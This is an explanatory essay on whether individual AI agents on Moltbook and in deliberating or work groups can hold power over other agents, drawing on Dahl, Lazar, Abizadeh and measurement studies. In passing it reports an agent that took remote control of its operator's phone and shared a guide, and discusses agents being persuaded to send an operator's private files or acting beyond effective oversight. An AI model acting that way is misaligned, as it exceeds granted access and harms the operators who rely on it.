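# Power and influence of individual AI agents in communities of agents

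## AI agents, the communities they form, and how those communities are recorded

An AI agent is a language model run inside software that gives it memory, tools and the ability to act over many steps. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can take an instruction such as "keep my calendar in order", read the relevant email, call other programs, check the result and carry on for hours. Most agents work for one person and mainly deal with them. Since January 2026, however, large numbers of agents have written to one another on a public forum called Moltbook, and elsewhere agents debate questions in groups and hand each other work. In human groups of any size, some members end up with far more influence than others. Whether a single agent can gain that kind of influence among other agents depends partly on what counts as the agent.

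### Agent, account, instance, model, operator

Suppose someone installs OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source assistant program, and connects it to a language model. She gives it instructions and access to her files, and has it register on a forum as harbour_clerk. She is the operator, because she set the agent up and can instruct it or stop it. The account is harbour_clerk. The model is the trained network, including its weights (the numbers fixed in training). Thousands of other people may be using the same model at the same moment, and each running copy is an instance. The agent is the model together with the memory, tools and instructions she has given it.

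An agent's account and the model that writes its posts can change independently. If the person running the account switches to a newer model, the account keeps its name, followers and reputation, but a different model writes its posts. That person could also open five more accounts on the same model, or write the posts themselves. Much of what agents appear to have written may in fact have been written by people.

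Researchers usually see only an agent's account. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network study of Moltbook, uses "agent" for any account that can post, comment or upvote. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats each account as one observed agent, because the researchers generally do not know the model, prompts, memory or tools behind it. Counts of "agents" on Moltbook are therefore counts of accounts. Digital Today reported in March 2026 that Moltbook's revised terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do.

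### Where agents meet

On an open platform, operators who do not know each other send their agents to a shared site. The agents have no common task, and any agent can address all the others. Moltbook is the largest such platform that outsiders have studied in detail.

A deliberating group is much smaller. A researcher or a company puts one question to a handful of agents. Each agent answers, reads the other answers and may revise its own over several rounds, until a vote, an average or an appointed judge determines the group's answer. A changed answer is the sign that one agent has swayed another. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents revised their choices when their own confidence was low and their peers seemed very sure.

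In a work group, the agents divide a job. One plans a piece of software, another writes the code, and a third reviews it. The coder receives the planner's output as an instruction, so the planner directs the coder, but only because a person set up the system that way.

Whoever runs a deliberating group or a work group can keep the full transcript and run the group again with one agent removed. Outsiders studying an open platform have only the data the site makes public, and nobody can rerun the platform's past activity without a given agent.

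### Are these groups a subject of their own?

One might test each agent separately and skip the study of groups. Lee and colleagues argue that this would miss too much. In their view a population of agents becomes a society, and calls for its own science, when it has four properties:

- individualized objectives: each agent pursues its own aim, or its user's, even where that conflicts with other agents or with the system;
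- rules and governance: a platform sets what agents may do, what they can see and what follows from a violation;
- autonomy: the agents, rather than their operators, make most of the decisions;
- scale and complexity: a large population interacts over a long period, and patterns appear that no single member explains.

The dispute is about the last of these. If one could predict a group's behavior from its members, testing agents individually would be enough. Lee and colleagues point to an experiment in which populations of agents settled on shared conventions and developed strong collective biases, although the individual agents were unbiased. Auditing each agent alone would have missed this. But they also note that the experiment had only two competing conventions and otherwise near-identical agents, so it shows that collective bias can emerge this way, but not how common it is among the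 varied agents of an open platform.

By this standard, no existing system is a full society. Trading algorithms lack autonomy because they carry out fixed strategies, so any society would consist of the firms that use them. The planner, coder and reviewer in the coding team lack separate objectives because they all serve one goal. Moltbook is large enough, but its public traces do not show how far its agents act on their own decisions or whether they have stable aims.

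This test is stricter than necessary for studying power, because the planner has some power over the coder whether or not the two belong to a society. But the argument about measurement still applies. An agent's effect on others is a fact about the group, and nobody can find it by examining that agent alone.

### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, has said that he wrote none of the code and had his AI assistant build the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) explains that the design follows Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called "submolts", where other agents can vote posts up or down and discuss them in threaded comments. Approval from other agents adds to an account's karma, a running score of its standing. The feed can rank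 posts by their votes. Agents can also subscribe to submolts and follow one another. Humans may read the site, but it reserves posting for agents.

*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joined Moltbook in the site's first days. The operator sent the agent a link to a file of instructions. The agent downloaded several more files, registered through the site's API (the interface programs use to send it commands) and gave the operator a link. The operator then used that link to claim the account by posting publicly on X.

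One of those files drives the "heartbeat". OpenClaw wakes an agent at intervals to go through a list of chores, and Moltbook's instructions add an entry to the list. Under the launch version of that entry, an agent that had not visited for four hours was to fetch the current heartbeat file from moltbook.com and follow it. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an investigation by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that the recommended interval was 30 minutes by October 2026. On each visit the agent is meant to check its notifications, answer comments, read the feed and vote.

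The heartbeat keeps an account active without a human command for every action. It also lets one agent affect another. When the software fetches the feed, other agents' posts enter the model's input alongside the operator's instructions and the agent's stored memory, and the model's next output depends on all three.

The site's owner can influence agents more directly than any ordinary account can, because the agents fetch the site's heartbeat file and follow its instructions. Willison worried about what would happen if the owner turned malicious or someone broke into the site. Meta now owns Moltbook. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported the acquisition agreement on 10 March, with Moltbook's team joining Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

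### Moltbook in late 2026

The site is still running but is much less active than in its first weeks. De Marzo and colleagues collected its public activity from 27 January to 6 October 2026. About 124,000 accounts posted or commented in the peak week, near launch, and the weekly number has since dropped by more than a factor of ten. Each day in early October, the site received roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments but gained only a few tens of newly active accounts.

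Exame found that the site listed 2.92 million registered agents on 1 October and showed 214,000 of them as verified and linked to a human. De Marzo and colleagues counted 184,909 accounts that had posted or commented during the eight months they studied, about 6% of the registered total. Few accounts stayed active long enough to hold a lasting position in the community. Di Ciocco and colleagues, whose data end on 31 July, grouped accounts in five-day steps by the time between their first and last posts, and found tens of thousands of accounts per step below two weeks but only hundreds per step beyond three months.

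Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in Exame's sample for June to September, whereas the ten busiest accounts in the viral phase had written 6%. One account, neo_konsi_s2bw, wrote 1,251 of the 12,225 sampled posts. Another, vina, averaged 410 posts a day, although the public limit of one post every 30 minutes would allow only 48. The magazine could not establish whether such accounts are exempt or whether the site has stopped enforcing the limit. It sampled posts at four fixed times a day, so the exact share is uncertain, but sampling alone can't explain a rise from 6% to 52%. These figures don't measure how many of the posts were read.

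### From a list of comments to a network

To study who responds to whom, researchers turn the comment log into a directed network, where each account is a node and a link runs from each commenter to the account it answers. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), a reply to a comment points to that comment's author, any other comment points to the author of the post, and replies to oneself do not count. The weight of a link, $w_{ij}$, is the number of times account $i$ answered account $j$.

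*Let There Be Claws* uses a narrower rule, under which only top-level comments (those made directly on a post) create links. The choice matters even in a tiny case. Let agent A publish a post, and let four comments follow:

| Comment | Link if every reply counts | Link if only top-level comments count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B comments on A's post | B → A | B → A |
| 2. C comments on A's post | C → A | C → A |
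| 3. A replies to B's comment | A → B | none |
| 4. B replies to A's reply | B → A again | none |

If every reply counts, the network has three links, with $w_{BA} = 2$, $w_{CA} = 1$ and $w_{AB} = 1$. The weights add up to four, one for each comment. A and B reply to each other, so two of the three links are returned, and reciprocity (the share of links that are returned) is 2/3. Under the narrower rule there are two links, neither returned, and reciprocity is zero. This rule leaves out A's reply to B, so A appears to ignore everyone who writes to it. Reciprocity figures from two studies are comparable only if both studies defined links the same way.

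Readers can also misread the direction of the arrows. An arrow from B to A means that B responded to A. If A influenced B here, the influence ran the opposite way, from A's post to B's comment.

On the real platform, most accounts have no outgoing arrows because they never wrote a comment. In Di Ciocco and colleagues' data, 45,507 of the 183,565 accounts wrote at least one comment, and the other three quarters only posted.

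### What a comment log leaves out

Researchers' datasets are missing some comments. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) holds 1.2 million comments from 78 days, while *Form Without Function* (2026) holds 6.7 million from 40 days of the same site. Long threads are one known cause, because the site's API returns at most 100 comments per request and collectors must take extra steps to get the rest. *Let There Be Claws* cuts threads off at 100 comments. De Marzo and colleagues found that posts with 100 or more comments make up only 0.49% of posts but hold about 62% of all comments, so a log that truncates them omits replies to the accounts that drew the most response.

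Spam biases the record in the opposite direction. De Marzo and colleagues flagged and excluded 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with comments. Those posts carried around 10 million comments, about half of everything stored. If they had been included, they would have contributed about half the weight of any network built from the data.

Even a complete and clean log would not show that an agent had read a post if it left no comment, even if the post is now in its memory. Private messages would also be missing. Moltbook's installation files included one for messaging, and TechRadar reports that a security failure in the site's first week exposed a database containing thousands of private messages.

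Agents' actions away from the site may matter most. Willison quotes an agent that described how it had gained remote control of its operator's Android phone and linked to a setup guide. Another agent could follow that guide on its own operator's phone without replying. The first agent would have changed what the second one did, but the network would contain no arrow between them, because arrows represent replies, including courteous ones that change nothing.

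Can a single agent hold power in a community like this one, and what observation would show that it does? In the small example, A drew three of the four comments. Perhaps A's post changed what B and C did next. Or perhaps B and C commented on whatever was at the top of the feed when their heartbeats fired, and would have written much the same under any other post. Telling these apart requires knowing what B and C would have done if A had never posted, which a log of comments doesn't record.

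## What power and influence mean, and whether an AI agent can have them

A well-known definition of power rests on a comparison that is missing from a comment log. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends cars left or right at a junction where most would otherwise go straight on does have power over the drivers.

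Dahl's street-corner example has a close parallel on Moltbook. If an account posted "check your notifications on your next visit", most agents that read the post would probably do so, because that instruction is already in the site's heartbeat file. The account would have no more power over those agents than Dahl had over the drivers.

### From a definition to a number

Dahl expressed the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities. Let $w$ be something A does and $x$ a response that B might make. Then

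$$M = P(x \mid w) - P(x \mid \text{not } w)$$

In his example, the chance that a student called Jones will read a certain book over the holidays is 1 in 100. A polite request leaves it at 1 in 100, so $M = 0$. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in 100, so $M = 0.98$. $M$ can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the boy goes swimming instead.

Suppose an agent posts advice to back up memory files. Of every 100 agents that load the post, 12 make a backup within a day, but so do 9 of every 100 similar agents that never loaded it. Then $M = 0.12 - 0.09 = 0.03$, so the post accounts for only 3 of the 12 backups per 100 agents that load it.

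Dahl required that A's action come before B's response and that some connection exist between A and B. He illustrated the timing with a company whose president announces new policies, with which the top officials immediately comply. The head of sales, however, had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand. Anyone who looked only at the announcements and the compliance would wrongly credit the president. The requirement of a connection matters more among AI agents than among people, because two instances of the same model can write nearly identical posts without either having read the other's.

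A full description of A's power would also give its base (the resources A can draw on), its means (how A uses them) and its scope (which of B's responses A can affect). Dahl doubted that anyone could combine all this into one score. For example, he could almost always get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary. The same difficulty would arise in comparing an agent that always gets three colleagues to run its tests with one that slightly shifts what 10,000 readers recommend.

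### Influence, power over others, and power to act

Dahl used "power" and "influence" interchangeably, but distinguishing them is useful for AI agents. Influence is the difference one agent makes to what another believes or does, and the backup post had some influence. Power over others is a lasting ability to affect them substantially. One successful post is weak evidence of that ability, because the advice may have worked only that week or only on that subject.

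The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) presents several classic definitions that require more than Dahl's. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship could "carry out his own will despite resistance". The political theorist Steven Lukes wrote in 1974 that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. An AI agent may have neither a will nor interests, so both definitions make it harder to argue that agents can hold power or be subject to it.

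Lukes's 1974 wording also ties power to its exercise. In 2005 he changed his mind and, like the philosopher Peter Morriss, treated power as a capacity that its holder may never use. A judge who has jailed nobody this year still has the power to jail people. If Morriss and the later Lukes are right, a record of what agents did can show only the power they used.

It may even miss power that is getting results. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes and carry them out without being told. When a police officer starts building a case against him, they kill the officer before the godfather has even heard of the threat. Abizadeh uses the term "elicitory power" for this ability to get what one wants without acting. In a coding team, a coder might stop proposing a certain library because the reviewer agent has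 always rejected it. The reviewer would then be shaping the code, even though the day's transcript would contain no instruction from it.

Power over others also differs from power to do something. An agent with a payment card can book a flight without necessarily having power over anyone. Theorists disagree about how fundamental the difference is. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) discusses an exchange in which Pamela Pansardi denied that the distinction was useful and Morriss defended it.

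In *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions* (2015), the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi analyzes how an agent's own powers create power over others. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), from his institute at Italy's National Research Council, explains how this works for both people and artificial agents. An agent has the power to reach a goal if it has the ability and resources to do so in a given context, with a probability of success above some threshold. Agent B depends on agent A when B lacks that power for one of its own goals and A has it.

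Suppose B wants to publish a software package and only A holds the signing key. B then depends on A, whether or not either of them knows it. A can't use this dependence until it knows about it, and B will act on what B believes. If B wrongly believes that A has the only key, A can bargain with B until B learns otherwise.

A's power over B depends on B's alternatives. If C also holds a key and either key will do, B can turn to C when A refuses, but if publishing takes both keys, A and C can each block B. The same paper estimates an agent's bargaining position when it needs help with its own task. The estimate counts only partners that can do the task and need something from the agent in return. Each adds at most $1/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the number of rival requests for that partner's help. With three such partners facing 0, 1 and 3 rival requests, the total is at most $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}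 = 1.75$. An agent with nothing to offer in return scores zero, even if many others could help it.

On this account, A can gain power over B without becoming any more capable, so a list of the agents' tools and skills would not show the change. For example, A might destroy a resource that B relied on, give B a new goal that B cannot reach alone, or convince B that A's competitors are unreliable.

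Ability also differs from permission, a distinction Carabelea, Boissier and Castelfranchi make for software agents. An agent with the repository password can delete the code even if nobody has authorized it to do so. A coordinator may have permission to assign work to others but lack the skill to do any of it.

### The agent or the structure around it

Suppose an account happens to publish a post just before many agents become active, so the post is at the top of the feed when they arrive. Two thousand of them read it, and many follow its advice. The post has a real effect, but mostly because of its timing and its rank in the feed.

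The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, accepts that social structures can be said to have power. A structure, for him, is roughly a network of roles, norms, incentives and shared beliefs that reliably shapes what happens to people. But he reserves "power over" for a relation between agents, because other concepts can describe what structures do. A structure can still give one agent power over another. On Moltbook, that structure would include the feed ranking and the heartbeat, and in a work group it would include the roles the designer assigned.

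The account whose timing was good may have been powerful or only lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) examines when to call people lucky rather than powerful, given that some people get what they want without trying. In Abizadeh's example, a man who takes out his wallet to give alms, and so attracts a mugger, has helped cause the robbery but has not exercised power, because he did not want to be robbed. To find out whether someone holds power before they exercise it, Abizadeh asks whether the outcome would occur if that person came to favor it. The account would hold power that rests on the structure of the site if it could pick next week's advice, publish it at the same hour and get the same response, but it was lucky if the timing was an accident that it could not repeat.

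Abizadeh also finds a fault in Dahl's test. In the example, three assassins push a car over a cliff with a victim in the trunk, though any two of them could have done it. If any one of them had not pushed, the victim would still have died, so none of them made the difference that Dahl requires.

Groups of agents can easily produce the same pattern. If three reviewers vote to reject a piece of code and two votes are enough, the code is still rejected when any one reviewer is removed, so $M = 0$ for each of them. Abizadeh applies a different test, under which an action contributes if it is a necessary part of some set of the actual conditions that would have been sufficient for the result. Any two of the votes are sufficient, and each vote is a necessary part of two such pairs, so each reviewer holds power together with the others. A researcher who reruns the group with one agent missing at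 a time would therefore find no power, but removing two at a time would reveal it.

### When a computer system holds power itself

Lazar writes mainly about people who use AI systems to exercise power, but he also asks whether a system could hold power itself. As a rough rule, he thinks A very likely has power over B if A can affect B substantially, A could act differently, and no other agent effectively controls A. The rule doesn't imply that A has no power when one of these conditions fails.

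A can affect B by changing B's prospects, B's options, or B's beliefs and desires. If both are AI agents, A might damage B's prospects of finishing a job by deleting B's memory files. Revoking B's access to a database would remove an option, and posting a persuasive argument might change what B believes.

Lazar then grades power by degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how substantial and robust A's effects on B are. Scope is the share of B's life, and the range of B's choices, that A can affect. Concentration depends on how many others A has power over. If a planner dictates everything a coder does on one project, but the coder never hears from it on nine others, the planner's power over the coder is high in degree but narrow in scope.

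Tiny effects on individuals can add up. Lazar's example is an evenly divided electorate in which someone can sway each voter by a fraction of a percent. Suppose 10,000 agents vote independently, each with a 50% chance of voting yes, and A raises each agent's chance to 50.5%. The expected number of yes votes rises only from 5,000 to 5,050. But the total typically differs from its expected value by only about 50 votes, so the chance of a yes majority rises from about 50% to about 84%. With 100 agents, the same nudge raises the chance of a yes majority only from 46% to 50%, because chance matters much more in a vote that small.

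The assumption of independence matters because, if many of the voters are instances of one model, their votes may shift together for reasons unrelated to A. The total would then vary more even without A's influence, and the same nudge from A would change the outcome less often.

### Could an AI agent hold power? An argument and its objections

With these definitions, one can argue that an AI agent is able to hold power over other agents:

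1. An AI agent can act on goals, in the sense that holding power requires.
2. It could act differently from the way it does.
3. Other agents can be subject to power.
4. It can affect them substantially, and can go on doing so.
5. Nobody else effectively controls how it does this.

An agent that meets all five conditions holds power over the others. Researchers can measure whether an agent has substantial and lasting effects, but measurement alone cannot settle the objections to the remaining premises.

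A skeptic might object to Weber's word "will" on the grounds that a language model only produces text, and the only will involved belongs to the person who wrote its instructions. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, addresses a more demanding question. He holds that a system has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and does what it does because of those goals and beliefs. To judge whether a system acts on goals, he uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" and asks whether treating the system as an agent explains its behavior well.

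Suppose an agent that has to arrange a meeting cannot open a colleague's calendar. It emails her, and when she does not reply, it contacts her assistant. We can predict what it will do next by assuming that it is trying to arrange the meeting, but not, in practice, by reading the model's weights. A script that answers every post with "great point!" can be explained without mentioning goals.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticizes List for treating functional autonomy as though it were free will, and cites research in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed that the robots were conscious. This research on how people judge robots bears more on blame and responsibility than on power. Lazar argues that the agency needed to exercise power is quite different from moral agency, and he does not claim that AI systems are sentient.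 Skeptics are still right to want evidence for each agent that goals explain its behavior, and a fluent post is not enough to show this.

The idea that a model "could have done otherwise" is harder to pin down. Given the same weights, input and settings, a model may produce the same output every time. Developers can add randomness to its choice of words, but picking a word at random is not the same as making a decision. List answers that freedom does not require unpredictable or indeterministic machinery. He discusses Dennett's example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could "do no other" when told to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett counted this as a free choice because Luther was the author of his action, even if he could not have acted differently. List thinks Luther could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning his values. On this view, freedom depends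 on whether different courses of action were open to the agent as an agent, even if its physics or code made one of them inevitable.

For an AI reviewer, "could do otherwise" could mean that it was able to approve the code, reject it or ask a question, and would have chosen differently given a good reason. One could test this by rerunning the reviewer with a note explaining that the apparent bug is harmless and seeing whether its verdict changes. But a simple scheduling program that gives each job to the worker with the shortest queue would also pass this kind of test, because it behaves differently when the queues change. Lazar suggests that a system that merely applies pre-programmed rules might be only a tool of the people who put it in place. The difference between the reviewer and the scheduler is then whether somebody settled the response in advance. That is a question about control,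 so "could do otherwise" adds little of its own to the case of AI agents.

Another objection is that if power over B means affecting B contrary to B's interests, and an AI agent has no interests, then nothing can have power over it. The best reply is to drop the requirement that the effect be contrary to B's interests. Of the ways Lazar lists to affect someone, only changing their prospects clearly presupposes that things can go better or worse for them. Another agent can still take away an AI agent's options or change the information its software holds. Castelfranchi's dependence account requires only that agents have goals. Dahl restricted his definition to people and human groups, but for the practical reason that he thought they gave scholars enough to study.

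B's operator has interests even if B does not. If A persuades B to send over the operator's private files, a person is worse off, but this harm shows A's power over that person, exercised through B. Lazar's moral objections to power rest on freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, and he states all of them in terms of people. So the claim that one agent has power over another can simply describe whose behavior depends on whose, without implying that anyone has been wronged.

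The strongest objection to saying that existing agents have power is that they only pass on someone else's. If an operator tells her agent to recruit testers for her app and other agents sign up, it is natural to conclude that she got them to do it. Lazar's control condition supports this objection, since he attributes the power to whoever has effective control of the system.

But power that comes from someone else can still be one's own. Dahl's policeman acts for the city, yet Dahl credits the policeman, in that role, with power over the drivers. Abizadeh goes further with a tyrant whose only aim is to carry out his religious adviser's directives. The tyrant is indifferent to his subjects, but their well-being depends entirely on what he does, and Abizadeh concludes that he exercises immense power. The adviser could have power too, just as an operator and her agent could both have power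 over the agents that signed up.

How much of the power or influence is the agent's depends on how much the operator left it to decide. Lee and colleagues allow that an agent can take a high-level goal from its user and still be autonomous, provided that the agent remains the main decision-maker. Suppose the operator wrote only "find testers", and the agent chose whom to approach, what to promise them and when to stop. It sent 200 messages overnight, and she read a summary at breakfast. She could switch the agent off at any time, but she did not control the messages in any useful sense, because she learned of them too late. Lazar describes systems of this kind, whose behavior comes from their own learning and whose speed and scale put them beyond the effective control of the people who deploy them. How closely real operators watch their agents is an empirical question.

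So the argument holds for an agent with real discretion, but only as a claim about what is possible. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems already have power and therefore count as actors in society. It argues this partly because they can act without human intervention at each step, and partly because their outputs shape judgment across very many individual decisions. These claims are about AI systems as a class. A million instances of one model might considerably shape public opinion even if no single agent had much effect on anyone.

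### Four cases

The first example is an account whose posts collect 5,000 upvotes each but do not change what anyone does. It recommends a note-taking tool. Three percent of its readers install the tool, and so do 3% of similar agents that never saw the post, so $M = 0$. In Dahl's terms, the account has a base of power that it has not turned into responses. Karma is a resource, and Morriss calls reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Keith Dowding replies that this need not be a fallacy, depending on how one measures the resources. For karma, the measure would have to show what it enables an account to get others to do.

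The account could still hold power that it has never used. So far it has only recommended things, but some readers might help with a job if it asked them. A researcher would have to see how readers responded to such a request to know. The account also affects others in a way its readers' behavior doesn't reveal, because each of its posts at the top of the feed pushes another post down. If its popularity regularly keeps rival topics out of view, it helps set the agenda, even though nobody follows its advice.

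In another example, one agent invents a template for status reports, and within a week 300 accounts are using it. The inventor has influenced those that would otherwise have written their reports differently. Some may have arrived at the same template independently, which is quite likely if they run on the same model and received similar instructions. Many of the others copied it from another account that had copied it, and have never come across the inventor.

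The template has no power, because it has no goals and does nothing. Whether its inventor has power depends on whether the accounts follow when it wants a change. Suppose the inventor publishes a second version. If 240 of the 300 accounts switch, it has continuing power over how they write. If none switch, it influenced them once but can no longer change what it started. It might even dislike what the copies have become, like the man with the wallet, who caused an outcome he never wanted.

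The scheduling program has much larger effects. It assigns each task by a fixed rule, and the agents in the work group do whatever it assigns. If a worker takes on a given task 98% of the time when the program assigns it and 2% of the time otherwise, then $M = 0.96$, almost as high as the figure for Dahl's threat to Jones. Yet the program has no discretion. Another program applying the same rule would make the same assignments, and they would change only if the rule did. Power over the workers therefore belongs to whoever can change the rule. Dahl's formula does not capture this, because it compares assigning a task with not assigning it, and $M$ would be just as high if a person made each decision.

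An agent whose requests others regularly carry out is the clearest candidate for having power. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests in a month and other agents fulfil 45 of them. On 50 comparable occasions when it made no request, they did the same work 5 times. Then $M = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If the pattern lasts and the requests cover work of some importance, the agent appears to have power over the others.

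But the other agents may do the same work for almost anyone who asks, because developers train many assistant models to be helpful. Suppose an unknown account sends the same 50 requests and the agents fulfil 40. That account's figure is $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$, so the regular requester's own standing adds only 0.1. Most of the requester's apparent power over the others would then be a weakness in them that any account could exploit. If the agents refuse the unknown account, the next step is to find out why they treat the regular requester differently. They may depend on something it controls, or someone may have given it the right to direct them.

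How much of the power is the agent's own also depends on what its operator does. If she writes each request and the agent only sends it, the agent resembles the scheduler. If she sets a broad goal and the agent decides what to request and from whom, a good part of the power is the agent's.

A measure of an agent's power would therefore have to capture:

- effect: what changed in other agents' beliefs, options or actions, as opposed to what they saw or upvoted;
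- counterfactual: what they would have done without the agent, or if another account had made the same request, and, where several agents decide together, what would have happened with more than one of them missing;
- durability: whether the agent could do it again next month, with a different request and without a lucky place in the feed;
- scope: how many agents it can affect and in which of their decisions, recorded separately from the size of the effect on each;
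- control: who could have redirected or stopped the agent in time, and whether a substitute with the same instructions would have brought about the same result.

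## Whether the power belongs to the account, the model or the human operator

Suppose harbour_clerk often asks other agents to test software patches, and they do so 60 times out of 100. On comparable occasions when it asks for nothing, they test the same patches 10 times out of 100, so $M = 0.5$. To find out where this effect comes from, one could change one thing at a time and count again. With invented figures:

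| Change | Result per 100 requests | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 patches tested | |
| A new account posts the same requests | 25 patches tested | Most of the effect depends on the name |
| Another model runs harbour_clerk, with the same files | 55 patches tested | Little depends on this model |
| The operator tells harbour_clerk to ask for translations instead | 10 patches tested, 58 texts translated | She can redirect the effect |

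Changing the account or the model shows what an agent's influence depends on, and changing the instructions shows who can control that influence, which is the subject of Lazar's control condition. The losses of influence from each change may not add up to the total. For example, if other agents comply only when a familiar name makes a well-argued request, removing either the name or the argument removes all of the influence.

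### Five possible holders

The power belongs to the account only if other agents are responding to its name, its karma or what they remember of it. Posting the same text under a new name would test this. An account makes no decisions, so its power is like that of an office, which can be used by whoever controls it. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz had found a flaw that would have let a stranger pose as any agent on Moltbook and edit any post. He then helped the site fix it.

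An instance usually lasts for one session, and the next one starts from the saved files. Power would belong to the instance itself if it came from something that exists only in that running copy. One could test this by stopping the instance halfway through a debate and starting a fresh copy from the same files. If the group's decision changes, perhaps the old copy had worked out an argument that it never wrote down. An instance can therefore have a lot of influence for an hour, but it rarely runs long enough to gain lasting power over anyone.

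A model would hold power if it pushed other agents in the same direction from many accounts, whatever the accounts' operators wanted. Showing this would require replacing the model in many accounts at once, not just in one.

There is some evidence against treating a model as a single actor. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week. Five used the same model and differed only in SOUL.md, the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's values and tone. Across these five, the average length of posts and comments ranged from 9 to 261 words, and the number of phrases of disagreement ranged from 3 to 33 per 100 sentences. Agents this different could still share a bias that no operator asked for, which might give the company that trained the model influence through all of them, especially if the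 model also tends to prevail in mixed groups.

The operator holds the power if the agent's effect on others follows her wishes and changes when her wishes change. The same experiment partly supports this, because rewriting SOUL.md changed behavior more than anything else the researchers tried. Agents with the default SOUL.md but different models averaged between 92 and 216 words, and those with different rules and memory settings averaged between 66 and 93. But each setting had only one agent, and the researchers had told the agent that averaged 9 words to speak rarely. They also measured only what their own agents wrote, so the results show that an operator can steer her agent but don't show whether the agent can influence others.

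The platform owner has power over the agents if they behave differently when the site's instructions change. *Form Without Function* used 41 archived snapshots to identify six such changes in 40 days. New rate limits and content filters altered behavior immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until the owner made it a step in the checklist agents follow on each visit. After a redesign of the heartbeat in March, daily posts halved. These are before-and-after comparisons on a live site, so other events may have contributed, but they would not easily explain why the checklist step had an effect when the advice did not.

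An agent might hold some of the site owner's power. According to The Daily Wire, Matt Schlicht's agent, Clawd Clawderberg, allegedly managed the site. Whether that power belonged to the agent would depend on how many of its decisions Schlicht reviewed.

### Inferring the human from the timing

Outsiders cannot swap the model or rewrite the instructions of someone else's agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried instead to infer from the timing of posts whether a person was prompting an account. An agent left to its heartbeat should post fairly evenly, whereas a person can prompt it at any moment. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts:

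$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{mean gap}}$$

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of variation of about 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 22 hours give about 1.54. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

The first version of the study, dated 7 February 2026, covers 22,020 accounts. Of the 7,807 that had posted at least three times, 26.5% were classified as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

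Li then used a shutdown as a natural experiment. The security hole had forced Moltbook offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and the site reset every agent's login token, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected operators who were actively prompting their agents to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

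The study also identified the first account to post about each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, a lobster religion and manifestos against humanity. Three of those accounts were irregular, one was in between, and two had posted too little to classify. Li concluded that people had driven these stories.

Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of the total, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li took this as evidence that one person ran all four.

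Li estimated that human influence fades with a half-life of 0.65 reply levels as agents reply to one another. If that were right, about 34% of the influence would remain after one reply and 12% after two.

### Problems with the timing test

Irregular posting does not show that a person is involved. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) points out that an agent may wake off schedule because someone mentioned it, or miss a turn because it had run out of tokens or its operator's laptop was off. It may also check the site and choose not to post. One account, void_watcher, was active in clusters with long silences between them. Yet it answered three comments, all about three minutes old, with three different and substantial replies within 1.1 seconds, which is too fast for a person to have typed them.

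The post that Li identifies as the first about consciousness may be a similar case. Li describes it as a 28 January post about "error correction" in several fields, and this description matches a post by an account called Dominus. Lewis reports that Dominus published a 601-character comment that night, 0.43 seconds after its previous comment.

Regular posting does not show that an agent is making its own decisions, because a person can write a script that posts the same advertisement every four hours. The four busiest accounts were plainly automated, and Li still attributed their comments to a human campaign. At best, timing shows whether someone triggered a particular post, not who chose what it would say.

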